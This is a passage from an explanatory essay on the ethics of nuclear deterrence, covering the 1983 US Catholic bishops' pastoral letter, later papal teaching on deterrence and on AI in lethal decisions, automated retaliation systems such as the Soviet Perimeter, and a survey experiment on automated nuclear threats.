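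Lewis hoped and believed that American leaders and crews intended only justified retaliation. Anyone who intended more was a danger to mankind, he wrote, and should lose his post at once. The country didn't need such people, he argued, because a threat of justified retaliation would deter well enough. Even the most precise strike on Soviet missiles would destroy much else, since the Soviet Union had not kept its military targets separate from everything else. Soviet leaders would also fear losing the missiles, and they couldn't rule out that angry Americans would do worse than planned.

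Lewis admitted that this put him in the unwelcome company of strategists who believed a nuclear war could be won. Unlike them, he was optimistic about deterring a nuclear war and sceptical about fighting one. He wanted to limit retaliation because useless harm is bad, and did not need to argue that a limited threat would be more credible.

Kavka and Kenny suspected that a worse threat must lie behind this policy. They suspected that the United States would answer an all-out Soviet attack on its cities in kind, and that fear of this response was the only slim hope of keeping a nuclear war limited. Lewis replied that a country under all-out attack could not recognise the attack as all-out. He knew that the American war plan contained "massive attack options", but warned against inferring intentions from plans, since planners like to offer many options and a plan that nobody means to follow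 can still frighten the enemy. This makes the policy less innocent than it looks, because the plans he hoped nobody would carry out were part of the deterrent. If people would probably have carried them out under attack, then by Kavka's conditions the country intended to carry them out.

#### Does a limited threat depend on escalation?

If McMahan is right that a limited strike usually frightens the enemy only because it might escalate, the state is still using the prospect of mass killing as a threat, even if nobody has decided to carry it out.

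The contrast between Dworkin's two missile defences suggests a way to check whether a state's deterrent relies on the danger to civilians. Suppose both sides found a reliable way to stop a nuclear war after the first limited strike. If the state would then need a more frightening threat, rather than keeping its existing plans, it has been relying on that danger. One of Lewis's reasons for confidence passes this test, because the Soviet leaders would still fear losing their missiles, but his suggestion that the enemy would worry about what angry Americans might do fails it.

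Quinlan thought that people exaggerated the danger of escalation. He argued that people choose each step, unlike in a chemical chain reaction. Leaders on both sides would be appalled, would look for signs that the other was ready to stop, and would have enough well-protected weapons in reserve that they would not need to fire them for fear of losing them. The first nuclear explosion might shock them into ending the war. This makes it easier to believe that a limited strike could be proportionate. But Quinlan still considered the risk grave, and thought political leaders were right to emphasise it for the sake of deterrence. He also denied that a state could base deterrence only on very narrow uses, such as shooting down missiles, attacking submarines or firing a single demonstration shot at nothing. The harder problem, in his view, was how a final blow heavy enough to support deterrence could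 avoid being indiscriminate and disproportionate.

A defender of limited targeting therefore faces a trade-off, since making a strike safer for civilians usually weakens the threat. Langan argued that a state may in principle possess nuclear weapons because some uses of them are conceivably justified. McCormick compared Langan's examples to a battle between two ships at sea, and asked whether such a remote possibility could justify keeping an arsenal unrelated to it. A country that intended to use nuclear weapons only in such cases would need very different forces.

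Kavka also sees practical problems with a plan to spare cities. If a state announces the plan, its enemy can move its most valuable assets into the cities. If the state keeps the plan secret, its crews still believe they may have to destroy cities. And if the milder threat makes war more likely, the enemy's civilians may be in greater danger than before, from fallout or because the state abandons its restraint once the fighting starts.

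Of the four proposals, only limited targeting can change what everyone in the chain of command intends, and it does so only if the state would be satisfied with the limited threat even if its adversary feared nothing worse. A leader who bluffs doesn't intend to retaliate, but hides this from the people who would fire. A leader who thinks she is undecided may have an intention she doesn't recognize, and one who appeals only to the existence of the weapons could be in any of these states of mind. Outsiders can't easily tell which. American officials assured the Catholic bishops that it was not their policy to target Soviet civilians "as such", and the bishops had to decide how much weight to give that assurance.

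## What did the Catholic bishops conclude in 1983, and what does the Church teach now?

The bishops accepted that the assurance answered one objection but found that another remained. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops gave its reasons in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a pastoral letter, which is a teaching document that bishops address to their people. *The Challenge of Peace* condemned most uses of nuclear weapons, forbade anyone to intend to kill the innocent as part of deterrence, and still gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". It isn't obvious that these three positions are consistent.

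### From 1976 to the vote in Chicago

The American bishops had already taken a position twice. Their 1976 pastoral letter, *To Live in Christ Jesus*, set moral limits on what a government may declare it will do with its weapons. In 1979 Cardinal John Krol spoke for them in support of SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. He allowed that deterrence might have prevented a nuclear war, but he thought Catholics were dissatisfied with it because of the risk that it would fail.

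*The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, published in Crisis Magazine while the 1983 letter was still in draft, quotes the bishops' earlier position. They held that the declared intent to use strategic nuclear weapons was wrong, but they would tolerate possession as the lesser of two evils while negotiations moved towards phasing out deterrence. If hope of that disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to condemn possession as well as use. This position was uncomfortable because the weapons deter largely through the intent that the bishops condemned.

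After their general meeting of November 1980, the bishops appointed a committee to write a fuller statement. The committee produced drafts in June 1982, November 1982 and May 1983, according to the National Conference of Catholic Bishops. Pattison, a reporter for Catholic News Service, wrote that the work took five bishops most of three years. They heard from protesters against American nuclear strategy and people who had run it, and in January 1983 they met representatives of the European bishops at the Vatican.

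In June 1982, the month of the first draft, Pope John Paul II sent a message to a United Nations session on disarmament. He wrote that in current conditions deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable", as a step towards progressive disarmament and not as an end in itself. He added that nobody should be satisfied with this minimum. After that, the American bishops could hardly condemn deterrence outright, and they went from describing it as an evil to be tolerated to describing it as a policy acceptable on conditions. The pope's statement did not settle what a deterring state may intend.

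The bishops adopted the letter in Chicago on 3 May 1983 by 238 votes to 9. They also voted on the official summary, but the United States Catholic Conference (1983), which published it, warned readers that the summary is not part of the letter.

In paragraphs 9 and 10 of their 1983 letter, the bishops separated universally binding principles, such as the immunity of noncombatants, from their own applications of those principles to particular cases. The applications depend on circumstances that can change and that people of good will may interpret differently. Catholics must give these applications serious attention but are not bound by them in conscience. Their acceptance of deterrence is one of these applications, since the bishops say in paragraph 186 that they reached it through their own prudential judgements.

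### Which uses the bishops ruled out

The bishops first ruled out, in paragraph 147, using nuclear weapons to destroy population centres or other mainly civilian targets under any circumstances. They were repeating the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, which had called the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities a crime against God and man. A general council has far more authority than a national conference, so this is the most authoritative judgment in the letter.

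In paragraph 148, the bishops extended the ban to retaliation, even after an enemy has struck the country's own cities. They added that no Christian may rightfully carry out orders deliberately aimed at killing noncombatants. If the prime minister's sealed letter contained an order to fire at a city, a Catholic submarine commander would have to disobey it.

The bishops could see no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, on however small a scale. Expert witnesses had told them that commanders in battle probably couldn't keep strict control, so the number of weapons and the range of targets would grow quickly. The bishops' judgement conflicted with the strategy of NATO, the Western military alliance, which relied partly on the possibility of using nuclear weapons first to deter a conventional Soviet attack. They urged NATO to move rapidly towards a policy of "no first use", but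 in step with better non-nuclear defences, which they knew would take time. In paragraph 156 they acknowledged that NATO's refusal to promise this had some deterrent effect in the meantime. They therefore let the alliance benefit, for an interim period, from Soviet fear of an act that they thought it must never commit. They also gave "no first use" as an example of a judgement on which people of good will might differ.

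The remaining case was a limited nuclear reply to a nuclear attack, which the bishops questioned but did not forbid. In paragraph 158 they asked whether leaders would know what was happening and could make extraordinarily precise decisions from fragments of information. They also asked what would prevent computer errors in the middle of a nuclear exchange, given the accidents that happen in peacetime, and whether even a war that strategists called limited would not kill millions. They placed the burden of proof on anyone who thought such a war could stay within limits. In paragraph 193 they came very close to prohibiting any use of nuclear weapons, professing "profound skepticism" about its moral acceptability.

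### What the assurances about targets settled

In paragraph 178 the bishops applied the Wrongful Intentions Principle to deterrence, holding that a state may not try to prevent a nuclear war by intending to kill innocent people. According to the summary, Catholics must be resolved not to intend evil "even to save our own lives or the lives of those we love", which rules out any exception, including one like Kavka's for Special Deterrent Situations.

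Whether the United States had this intention was a question of fact, and government officials told the bishops in a series of statements that it was not American policy to target Soviet civilians "as such" or to use nuclear weapons deliberately to destroy population centres. The bishops concluded that this policy met the demand for noncombatant immunity, "in principle at least".

If the officials had admitted an intention to kill the innocent, the bishops' binding principle would have required them to condemn the policy. The officials' assurance instead moved the dispute from discrimination to proportionality. The ban on intentionally killing the innocent has no exceptions, but the bishops conceded in paragraph 181 that judgements of proportionality are always open to differing evaluations.

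The bishops' advisers told them that the American war plan identified 60 "military" targets within the city of Moscow and 40,000 in the whole Soviet Union. Administration officials hoped to keep any nuclear exchange limited, but readily admitted that they were prepared to retaliate massively if necessary. The officials also agreed that a substantial exchange aimed only at military targets would kill almost as many people as direct attacks on cities.

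The bishops therefore did not accept the assurance as proof that the policy was moral. In paragraph 182 they judged that strikes on industrial or economic targets in heavily populated areas could well be disproportionate even if nobody aimed at civilians. They criticized the distinction more harshly in paragraph 193, writing that it would be "a perverted political policy or moral casuistry" to justify a weapon that "indirectly" killed a million people because they happened to live near a military target.

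### The conditions

Their reasons for accepting deterrence at all came from their reading of John Paul II. In paragraphs 174 and 175 they named two things that need protecting. One is the world's safety from nuclear war, and the other is the freedom and independence of nations, including small ones that a stronger neighbour might threaten. A balance of forces might protect both for the time being. In paragraph 188 the bishops attached these conditions:

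1. Deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. Plans for a long nuclear war, or for "prevailing" in one, are unacceptable.
2. A state may have enough weapons to deter, which the bishops called "sufficiency", but it may not seek superiority.
3. Deterrence must serve as a step towards progressive disarmament. The state must judge each new weapon or change of strategy by whether it makes such disarmament more likely.

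The bishops therefore opposed American weapons that were easy to destroy on the ground but could quickly destroy hardened targets such as missile silos, because they seemed useful mainly for striking first. They also opposed anything that blurred the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. They supported deep cuts in both the American and Soviet arsenals, a complete ban on nuclear tests, and a verifiable agreement to stop testing, producing and deploying new nuclear weapons systems. They wanted short-range weapons removed, along with any that an advancing army might overrun early in a war, forcing a hurried decision about whether to use them. In paragraph 205 they encouraged the United States to take limited first steps for a fixed period and see whether the Soviet Union responded, though they did not advocate unilateral disarmament.

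The bishops' requirement in paragraph 189 remains especially relevant. They asked governments to ensure that sophisticated command systems did not become "mere hair triggers for automatic launch on warning". Launch on warning means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed.

In 1979, Krol said what would follow if hope of disarmament disappeared. The bishops gave no comparable warning when they set their conditions in 1983, so a government could fail to meet those conditions for years without knowing whether it had lost the bishops' acceptance.

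### Accepting the weapons and forbidding the intention

The bishops' own findings make it hard to avoid asking, as they did in paragraph 137, whether a nation may threaten to do what it may never do, and whether it may possess weapons it may never use.

The summary forbids intending a disproportionate strike as well as an indiscriminate one. The summary is not part of the letter, but this rule also follows from the Wrongful Intentions Principle, because a disproportionate strike is wrong. American officials had told the bishops that they were prepared to retaliate massively, which the bishops thought would be disproportionate. If being prepared included a settled intention to retaliate massively when necessary, the American deterrent depended on an intention that the bishops forbade.

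A defender of the letter can reply that the bishops never endorsed American policy. In paragraph 187 they said they could not approve every weapon or doctrine that a government put forward in the name of deterrence, and in paragraph 195 they asked people to examine with the greatest care any government's claim that its policy is moral. On this reading, the bishops accepted a possible form of deterrence in which nobody intends a forbidden strike, and the United States would have to change its plans to adopt it.

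This position is consistent, but it allows the officers of such a state to plan only for a discriminate and proportionate strike, and the bishops doubted that one was possible. If it isn't, the state may keep its weapons but has no permissible plan for using them. Its deterrent would then work best when the enemy suspected that it was prepared to use them anyway.

Another defence is that a state with a huge inherited arsenal might be unable to dismantle it safely overnight, so it is allowed to keep the weapons while it reduces them. That seems reasonable for the weapons, but people can give up an intention much faster than they can dismantle a missile, and an absolute prohibition requires them to do so at once. The bishops would have to tell officers to stop intending massive retaliation while the missiles were still in place. Paragraph 148 comes close to this where the retaliation is aimed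 at civilians. If Catholic officers followed it and the enemy found out, the threat would deter less.

The letter therefore works better as a programme for reforming deterrence than as a judgment on the deterrent the United States had in 1983.

### Too permissive or too imprudent?

Grisez, Finnis and Boyle shared the bishops' principle and disagreed with the letter mainly about a fact. They held that deterrence relies on the prospect of civilian deaths wherever the missiles are aimed. If they were right, an assurance about targets cannot remove the intention to kill the innocent, and the policy is wrong by the bishops' own standard in paragraph 178. The officials' readiness to retaliate massively is evidence that deterrence does rely on that prospect.

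Some bishops also wanted to go further. In paragraphs 197 and 198, their colleagues respectfully reported their objections that deterrence had not started any substantial disarmament and that governments might cite even a conditional acceptance to justify building more weapons.

The bishops replied in paragraph 192 that most calls for complete condemnation emphasised the risk that a deliberate or accidental explosion might escalate beyond any moral purpose, and that being sure of this would require highly technical judgements about hypothetical events. This is a fair answer to an argument from risk, but it does not answer Grisez, whose objection would stand even if the risk of war were zero. The bishops' best reply to him is that the government had denied having the intention he objected to, and that they lacked the evidence to say it was lying. The strength of that reply depends on how much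 the government left out of its denial by using the qualifier "as such".

Critics on the other side thought the letter would weaken the West. Michael Novak replied in *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age* (1983) that a state has a duty to protect innocent people from aggression and that giving up an effective deterrent would betray that duty. Also in 1983, Wohlstetter, who had worried in the 1950s about bombers that could not survive an attack, complained in *Commentary* that the bishops were discouraging the accurate weapons that might let a state retaliate without slaughtering civilians.

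Wohlstetter had found a real difficulty, and the bishops knew about it. In paragraph 184 they agreed that aiming at military forces was preferable for protecting civilians. But weapons that can hit missile silos may make the other side fear losing its means of retaliation, and so be more willing to fire first in a crisis. They also pointed out that although accuracy reduces the deaths from a single explosion, many accurate weapons could still kill a very large number of people. They answered the charge of imprudence by saying that former officials also doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war. They had also declined to demand unilateral disarmament, and had given NATO time to build up other defences.

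The French bishops judged deterrence more favorably in November 1983. In *Gagner la paix* ("Winning the Peace"), they distinguished threatening to use nuclear weapons from using them, and did not find it evident that the threat is immoral if the use is. Two conferences of Catholic bishops thus disagreed within months about whether it is wrong to threaten an act that would be wrong to carry out, which suggests that Catholic teaching had not settled the question.

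When the letter appeared, the American Jesuit magazine America said that the letter's third part, on building peace, might prove more valuable than its judgements about particular uses of the weapons. Philosophers, at least, have given more attention to the judgements on use and deterrence.

### From acceptance to condemnation

Ten years later, after the end of the Cold War, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace* (1993) made the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons a policy goal as well as a moral ideal. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, which John Paul II had approved in 1992 as a statement of doctrine for the whole Church, was more cautious. It records "strong moral reservations" about deterrence by accumulating arms but does not forbid it outright.

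Pope Francis went much further in a speech at the Vatican on 10 November 2017. After speaking of the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons and the risk that one might go off by mistake, he said that people should firmly condemn the threat to use them and "their very possession". He repeated at Hiroshima in 2019 that possessing them is immoral. Speeches carry less weight than an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, but Francis had condemned the possession of nuclear weapons, which the American bishops tolerated in 1979 and accepted on conditions in 1983.

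One can reach his conclusion from the 1983 letter without changing any of its principles. If states no longer use deterrence as a step towards disarmament, they fail the third condition. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat expresses ‘profound concern’ about nuclear landscape* quotes Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, who represents the Vatican at the United Nations, as saying in October 2026 that states are modernising and expanding their arsenals. On that evidence, deterrence no longer meets the letter's conditions for accepting it.

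Francis, however, condemned possession because of nuclear weapons' catastrophic effects and the danger of an accident, which both existed in 1983 and do not depend on how negotiations are going. He did not base his argument on what leaders privately intend, so it would still apply to a leader who proved that she was bluffing, because she would still possess the weapons. His argument is closer to McMahan's principle about risking a wrong than to the Wrongful Intentions Principle, although he did not allow, as McMahan does, that good enough consequences might justify possession.

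His successor, Leo XIV, has also criticized nuclear deterrence. In *Towards an “unarmed and disarming” peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Leo XIV (2025) wrote that deterrence reflects how irrationally states deal with one another, relying on "fear and domination by force" instead of law, justice and trust. Popes issue a message for this day every year as part of their ordinary teaching. In July 2026, The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges nuclear disarmament in new book* reported that he had written in a foreword that true peace comes through disarmament rather than deterrence.

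Vatican diplomats have been blunter. The Holy See (2025), the Church's central government, told the United Nations in October 2025 that building peace on the threat of total destruction is "both morally indefensible and strategically unsustainable". In a speech of 29 April, the Holy See (2026) objected to any system of security that relies on a credible threat of indiscriminate destruction. Two days later, the Holy See (2026) asked every state to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession. These diplomatic speeches show what the Vatican wants governments to do, but they do not define doctrine.

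In paragraph 192 of his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo wrote that the "just war" theory is "now outdated" because people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. He made an exception for self-defence in the strictest sense. Angelus News' *In the face of war, there is no room for resignation* reports that he upheld the right of governments to legitimate defence at an audience on 25 November 2026. America (2026) argued that the sentence about just war had drawn far too much attention. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* objected that the pope's claim departs from almost two thousand years of Church history and from Augustine, who founded both the theory and the pope's own tradition.

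The dispute matters for deterrence because the bishops of 1983 took their tests of discrimination and proportionality from the just-war tradition. Leo objects to people who use just-war theory to permit wars, whereas the bishops mainly used it to forbid ways of fighting, so his objection does not seem to weaken their ban on destroying cities. It has more force against a limited nuclear reply to a nuclear attack, which the bishops did not quite rule out. A defender of such a reply would now have to argue that it was self-defence in the strictest sense.

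### Machines that decide to kill

Recent popes have also developed a rule about who or what may make the decision to kill. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes Francis as saying in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, raised the same concern in January 2025. Francis approved the note, but it ranks below an encyclical because two Vatican departments released it, as the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* explains. Aleteia (2026), a Catholic news site, quotes the note's warning that people who fight by remote control become less aware of the devastation they cause and feel less responsible for it, and reports that the Vatican wants a ban on weapons that use AI. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero,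 the Vatican's envoy in Geneva, repeated the rule about life-and-death decisions when he called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, as The Catholic Herald (2025) reported.

In his peace message, Leo described a growing tendency among political and military leaders to shirk responsibility by "delegating" decisions about life and death to machines. He prohibited this in *Magnifica Humanitas*, the most authoritative of these texts. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), quotes the central sentence from paragraph 198: "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". Leo's reason is that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person, so it cannot be reduced to calculation. In paragraph 200 he requires a clear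 chain of responsibility leading to a human being. Human Rights Watch quotes his requirement that the decision to use lethal force remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

Vatican diplomats also worry about AI in nuclear systems even when a human still gives the order. In September 2026, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric*, El-Kassis said that AI could leave leaders less time to decide, add new sources of error, and put more pressure on human judgement. The American bishops had a similar aim when they warned about hair triggers in 1983.

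Leo's rule about delegation forbids some systems that the 1983 rules might have allowed. Suppose a state built an automatic system to retaliate only against one remote missile base, with no civilians nearby. The strike might satisfy discrimination and conceivably proportionality, so the bishops might not have objected to intending it. Paragraph 198 would still forbid the system if it made the decision to fire. The state could answer that the leader who switched it on had already made that decision, with her conscience fully engaged, and had left only the timing to the machine. It would then have to explain how she kept effective control over a launch that might happen after her death.

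## How would a machine hold the threat, and would it be believed?

How much control a leader keeps over an automatic launch depends on the system's design. People use phrases such as "automatic retaliation" for at least four designs, which leave the last human decision to different people at different times.

### Four designs

A handover system monitors for signs of an attack and for a break in contact with the leadership. If it detects both, it gives a surviving officer the authority and the codes to fire. The officer decides after the attack whether to launch, so strictly speaking this isn't a machine-held threat. The arrangement resembles a British prime minister's letter that leaves the choice to the submarine commander.

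A system with a fixed rule and an override launches when its sensors register certain conditions, such as several nuclear explosions and lost contact with the capital, unless somebody stops it. A leader switches the system on, but the person with the override makes the last decision, which is whether to stop the launch. They make it after the conditions have been met, so the override is useful only if they are alive, understand what is happening and have enough time. If the only override is in the capital and the capital has been destroyed, nobody can stop the launch.

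A leader makes the last decision about an irrevocable device when she switches it on, before any attack. If the device runs for 20 years, her successors will live with a threat they didn't make and can't withdraw.

In *Delegating Destruction* (*International Organization*, 2026), the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz distinguish systems that follow hard-coded rules from machine-learning programs, which infer patterns from training data and then act without explicit instructions. With a learning system, the leader may still decide in advance what should happen if there is an attack, but the software determines at the time whether one is under way. Unless the system has an override, no human makes any decision after she switches it on. She can't read a trained model to find out what will trigger it, as she could with a fixed rule. Schwartz and Horowitz also point out that there is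 little real data on nuclear war to train such a model with.

### Why give up the choice?

An attacker may doubt that its victim would be able or willing to retaliate. A machine could reduce both doubts, because it might still work after the victim's leaders are dead and would lack a human's reluctance to kill millions of people for no benefit.

The economist Thomas Schelling addressed the doubt about will in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he described "the threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their study, retells one of his illustrations, in which two mountain climbers are tied together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, which makes a fatal slip more likely without anyone choosing it, and the other may give in to avoid the danger.

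Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme case of removing human choice from retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a Doomsday Machine, in which a computer linked to sensors across the United States would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn thought the machine would be very frightening and its threat hard to doubt, but he considered it unacceptable because nobody could control it once something went wrong. Stanley Kubrick used the idea in his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), whose title character praises a decision-making process "which rules out human meddling".

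A real automatic launcher would frighten an enemy partly through the certainty of retaliation, as Kahn's machine does, and partly through the risk of an accident, which is how Schelling's climber frightens his partner. It would retaliate after an attack, but it might also fire when there had been none.

States can also make it harder to back down from a threat by giving launch authority to junior officers, staking a leader's reputation on a public threat, or keeping missiles on high alert. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that all of these still require somebody to decide to fire, which may be irrational when the time comes, so an enemy can hope that nobody will. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who thinks giving a computer the power to carry out a commitment may be "the most extreme form of tying hands".

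### The Soviet system

The Soviet Union built something close to this, a system called Perimeter and nicknamed Dead Hand. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, learned about it from Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details. His account, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), and later descriptions suggest that it works in this order:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, switches the system on. It sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allows the bunker to operate on its own.
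2. Sensors measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they find it, the system checks whether it still has contact with the General Staff. According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio enthusiasts' site, it shuts down if the links are working and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, since somebody is presumably alive to give the order. A dead line counts as evidence that the leaders have been killed.
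4. The system then transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. Once there is an order to fire, a buried antenna transmits it to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets launch automatically and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order. The nuclear missiles then fire without any action by their own crews.

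On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual in the test. Blair later learned that the test was an exercise of Perimeter. The first missile received instructions from a radio station near Moscow and relayed them from space to the second, which flew from its silo in Kazakhstan to a test area in Kamchatka.

Accounts differ on what the people in the bunker do. Blair wrote that a small team was needed only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Nicholas Thompson's 2009 report in Wired, as summarized by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes a single man in a hidden bunker with the authority to retaliate and a launch button. If Thompson is right, Perimeter is a handover system, and this man faces the same choice as the British submarine commander. Blair's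 account makes it closer to a fixed rule, and the only override after an attack may be the team's refusal to do its job.

On either account, Perimeter is only partly automatic. It is normally dormant, so the General Staff has to decide that a crisis is serious enough to switch it on, and the launch still needs people in the bunker.

Both superpowers feared that an attack might kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. Blair (2014) reports that successive American presidents gave senior and mid-grade generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. The Soviet leadership found it unthinkable to give its officers that authority, because its political culture depended on control from the top. It automated retaliation instead. Kavka had listed a person and a machine as alternative retaliation-agents, and each government chose a different one.

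The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which is odd if its purpose was to deter an enemy. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes an explanation that two of Thompson's Russian sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, gave him. They said the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could wait, because the country could still retaliate if he waited too long and was killed. Perimeter can't have reassured the leaders completely, since Blair notes that the Soviet Union also adopted a policy of launching on warning.

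Perimeter's current condition is uncertain. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed and was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved. Schwartz and Horowitz write only that it may still be active in some form. It is unclear from these statements whether the improvements have changed what the people in the bunker have to do.

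### A dead hand for America

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists in deterrence, proposed a more ambitious system. They argued that presidents had less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States in the 1950s. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six. An attack that fast could destroy the command system before the president decided what to do.

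Lowther and McGiffin saw four ways to deal with the shrinking time for responding to a nuclear attack. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, so that the president could decide afterwards. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could put its own fast missiles close to its adversaries, in the hope of frightening them into arms control. Or it could use artificial intelligence to detect an attack, choose among responses that the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that the last option went well beyond Perimeter, because the system would determine the response from its own assessment of the attack. They also admitted that AI had failed many times and that nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition. Their main concern, they said, was the shrinking time,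 whichever solution the country chose.

Other specialists criticized the proposal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) noted its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system, and a reply in War on the Rocks, the online magazine that had published the proposal, called such a system "a recipe for disaster".

About five years later, Lowther and McGiffin described the idea in more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. In peacetime, a newly elected president would work with advisers to choose a response to each of a range of possible attacks. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the chosen response that fitted it best, but the president would still have to order it. In automatic mode, the system would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president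 could switch from manual to automatic and tell the enemy they had done so.

As a safeguard, they also proposed that several algorithms of different design perform each task that relied on AI, and that a human be required to step in if the algorithms disagreed. They say that their system avoids giving decision-making authority to AI, which is partly right, since the president would have chosen every response in advance. But those responses would be to imagined attacks, and in automatic mode the software would decide whether a real attack had begun and which imagined one it most resembled. In that mode, the proposed system is a learning system that follows a rule set by a human.

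The argument from shrinking time is strongest for a country whose weapons would not survive an attack. A state with submarines at sea can wait, and needs only a way to pass on an order, which Britain provides with written orders kept in a safe. More survivable forces, an option Lowther and McGiffin themselves raised, would therefore remove much of the need for the machine, although they thought this would require a radical and expensive change of plans and would mean accepting many American deaths in the first strike.

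### What the nuclear states have promised

Most nuclear powers have moved the other way, at least in their public statements. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), a survey by a retired American general, lists the main ones. France, Britain and the United States promised in a 2022 working paper to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch. General Anthony Cotton, the commander of American nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability.

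Shanahan calls the consensus encouraging but nonbinding. The American government's draft of an international declaration on the military use of AI asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the published version didn't mention nuclear weapons. In 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He worried more that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems would shape what leaders believed without their knowing it.

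In 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The nine included Russia, North Korea and Israel, but also the United States, Britain and France. The last three had promised something very similar three years earlier. Their votes did not withdraw that promise, but suggest that these governments would rather make such a commitment themselves than accept the Assembly's demand.

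Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no comparable pledge. India's delegate told a General Assembly committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*. Later that month, ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* quoted Robin Geiss, who runs the UN's disarmament research institute, as saying that the margin for human judgement is "increasingly narrow, including in the nuclear domain". The nuclear powers have agreed on little else lately, and the conference that reviewed the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without consensus, as UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* reports.

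None of these pledges specifies which designs it forbids. They all seem to allow a handover system, since an officer gives the order, and to forbid an irrevocable device. But a government that built a fixed rule with an override could claim that humans remained in control because somebody could always stop the launch. Its critics could answer that failing to stop a launch is not the same as ordering one.

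### Testing the threat on British voters and politicians

Nobody has ever openly made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so there is no historical record of whether one would work. Schwartz and Horowitz ran an experiment on a threat very different from Perimeter's. They tested whether an aggressor could use automation to keep what it had taken.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, which has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

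Each participant read one of two versions. In the version without automation, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order to his military. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In this version, "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision, and the agencies confirmed that the order had been given and that the system was on.

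Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, a measure of the threat's credibility. They also said how strongly they would support or oppose Britain joining such an attack, a measure of the threat's effectiveness. Other questions asked about a mistaken launch, how threatening Russia seemed, military spending and nuclear disarmament.

#### Study 1

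In September 2023 Schwartz and Horowitz recruited 800 British citizens through an online survey company. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, and the chance of a mistaken launch more than 13 points higher, than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20 per cent against 10.9 per cent).

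Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing the line despite the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that some of them thought Russia was bluffing and some felt bound by Britain's commitment to defend Estonia.

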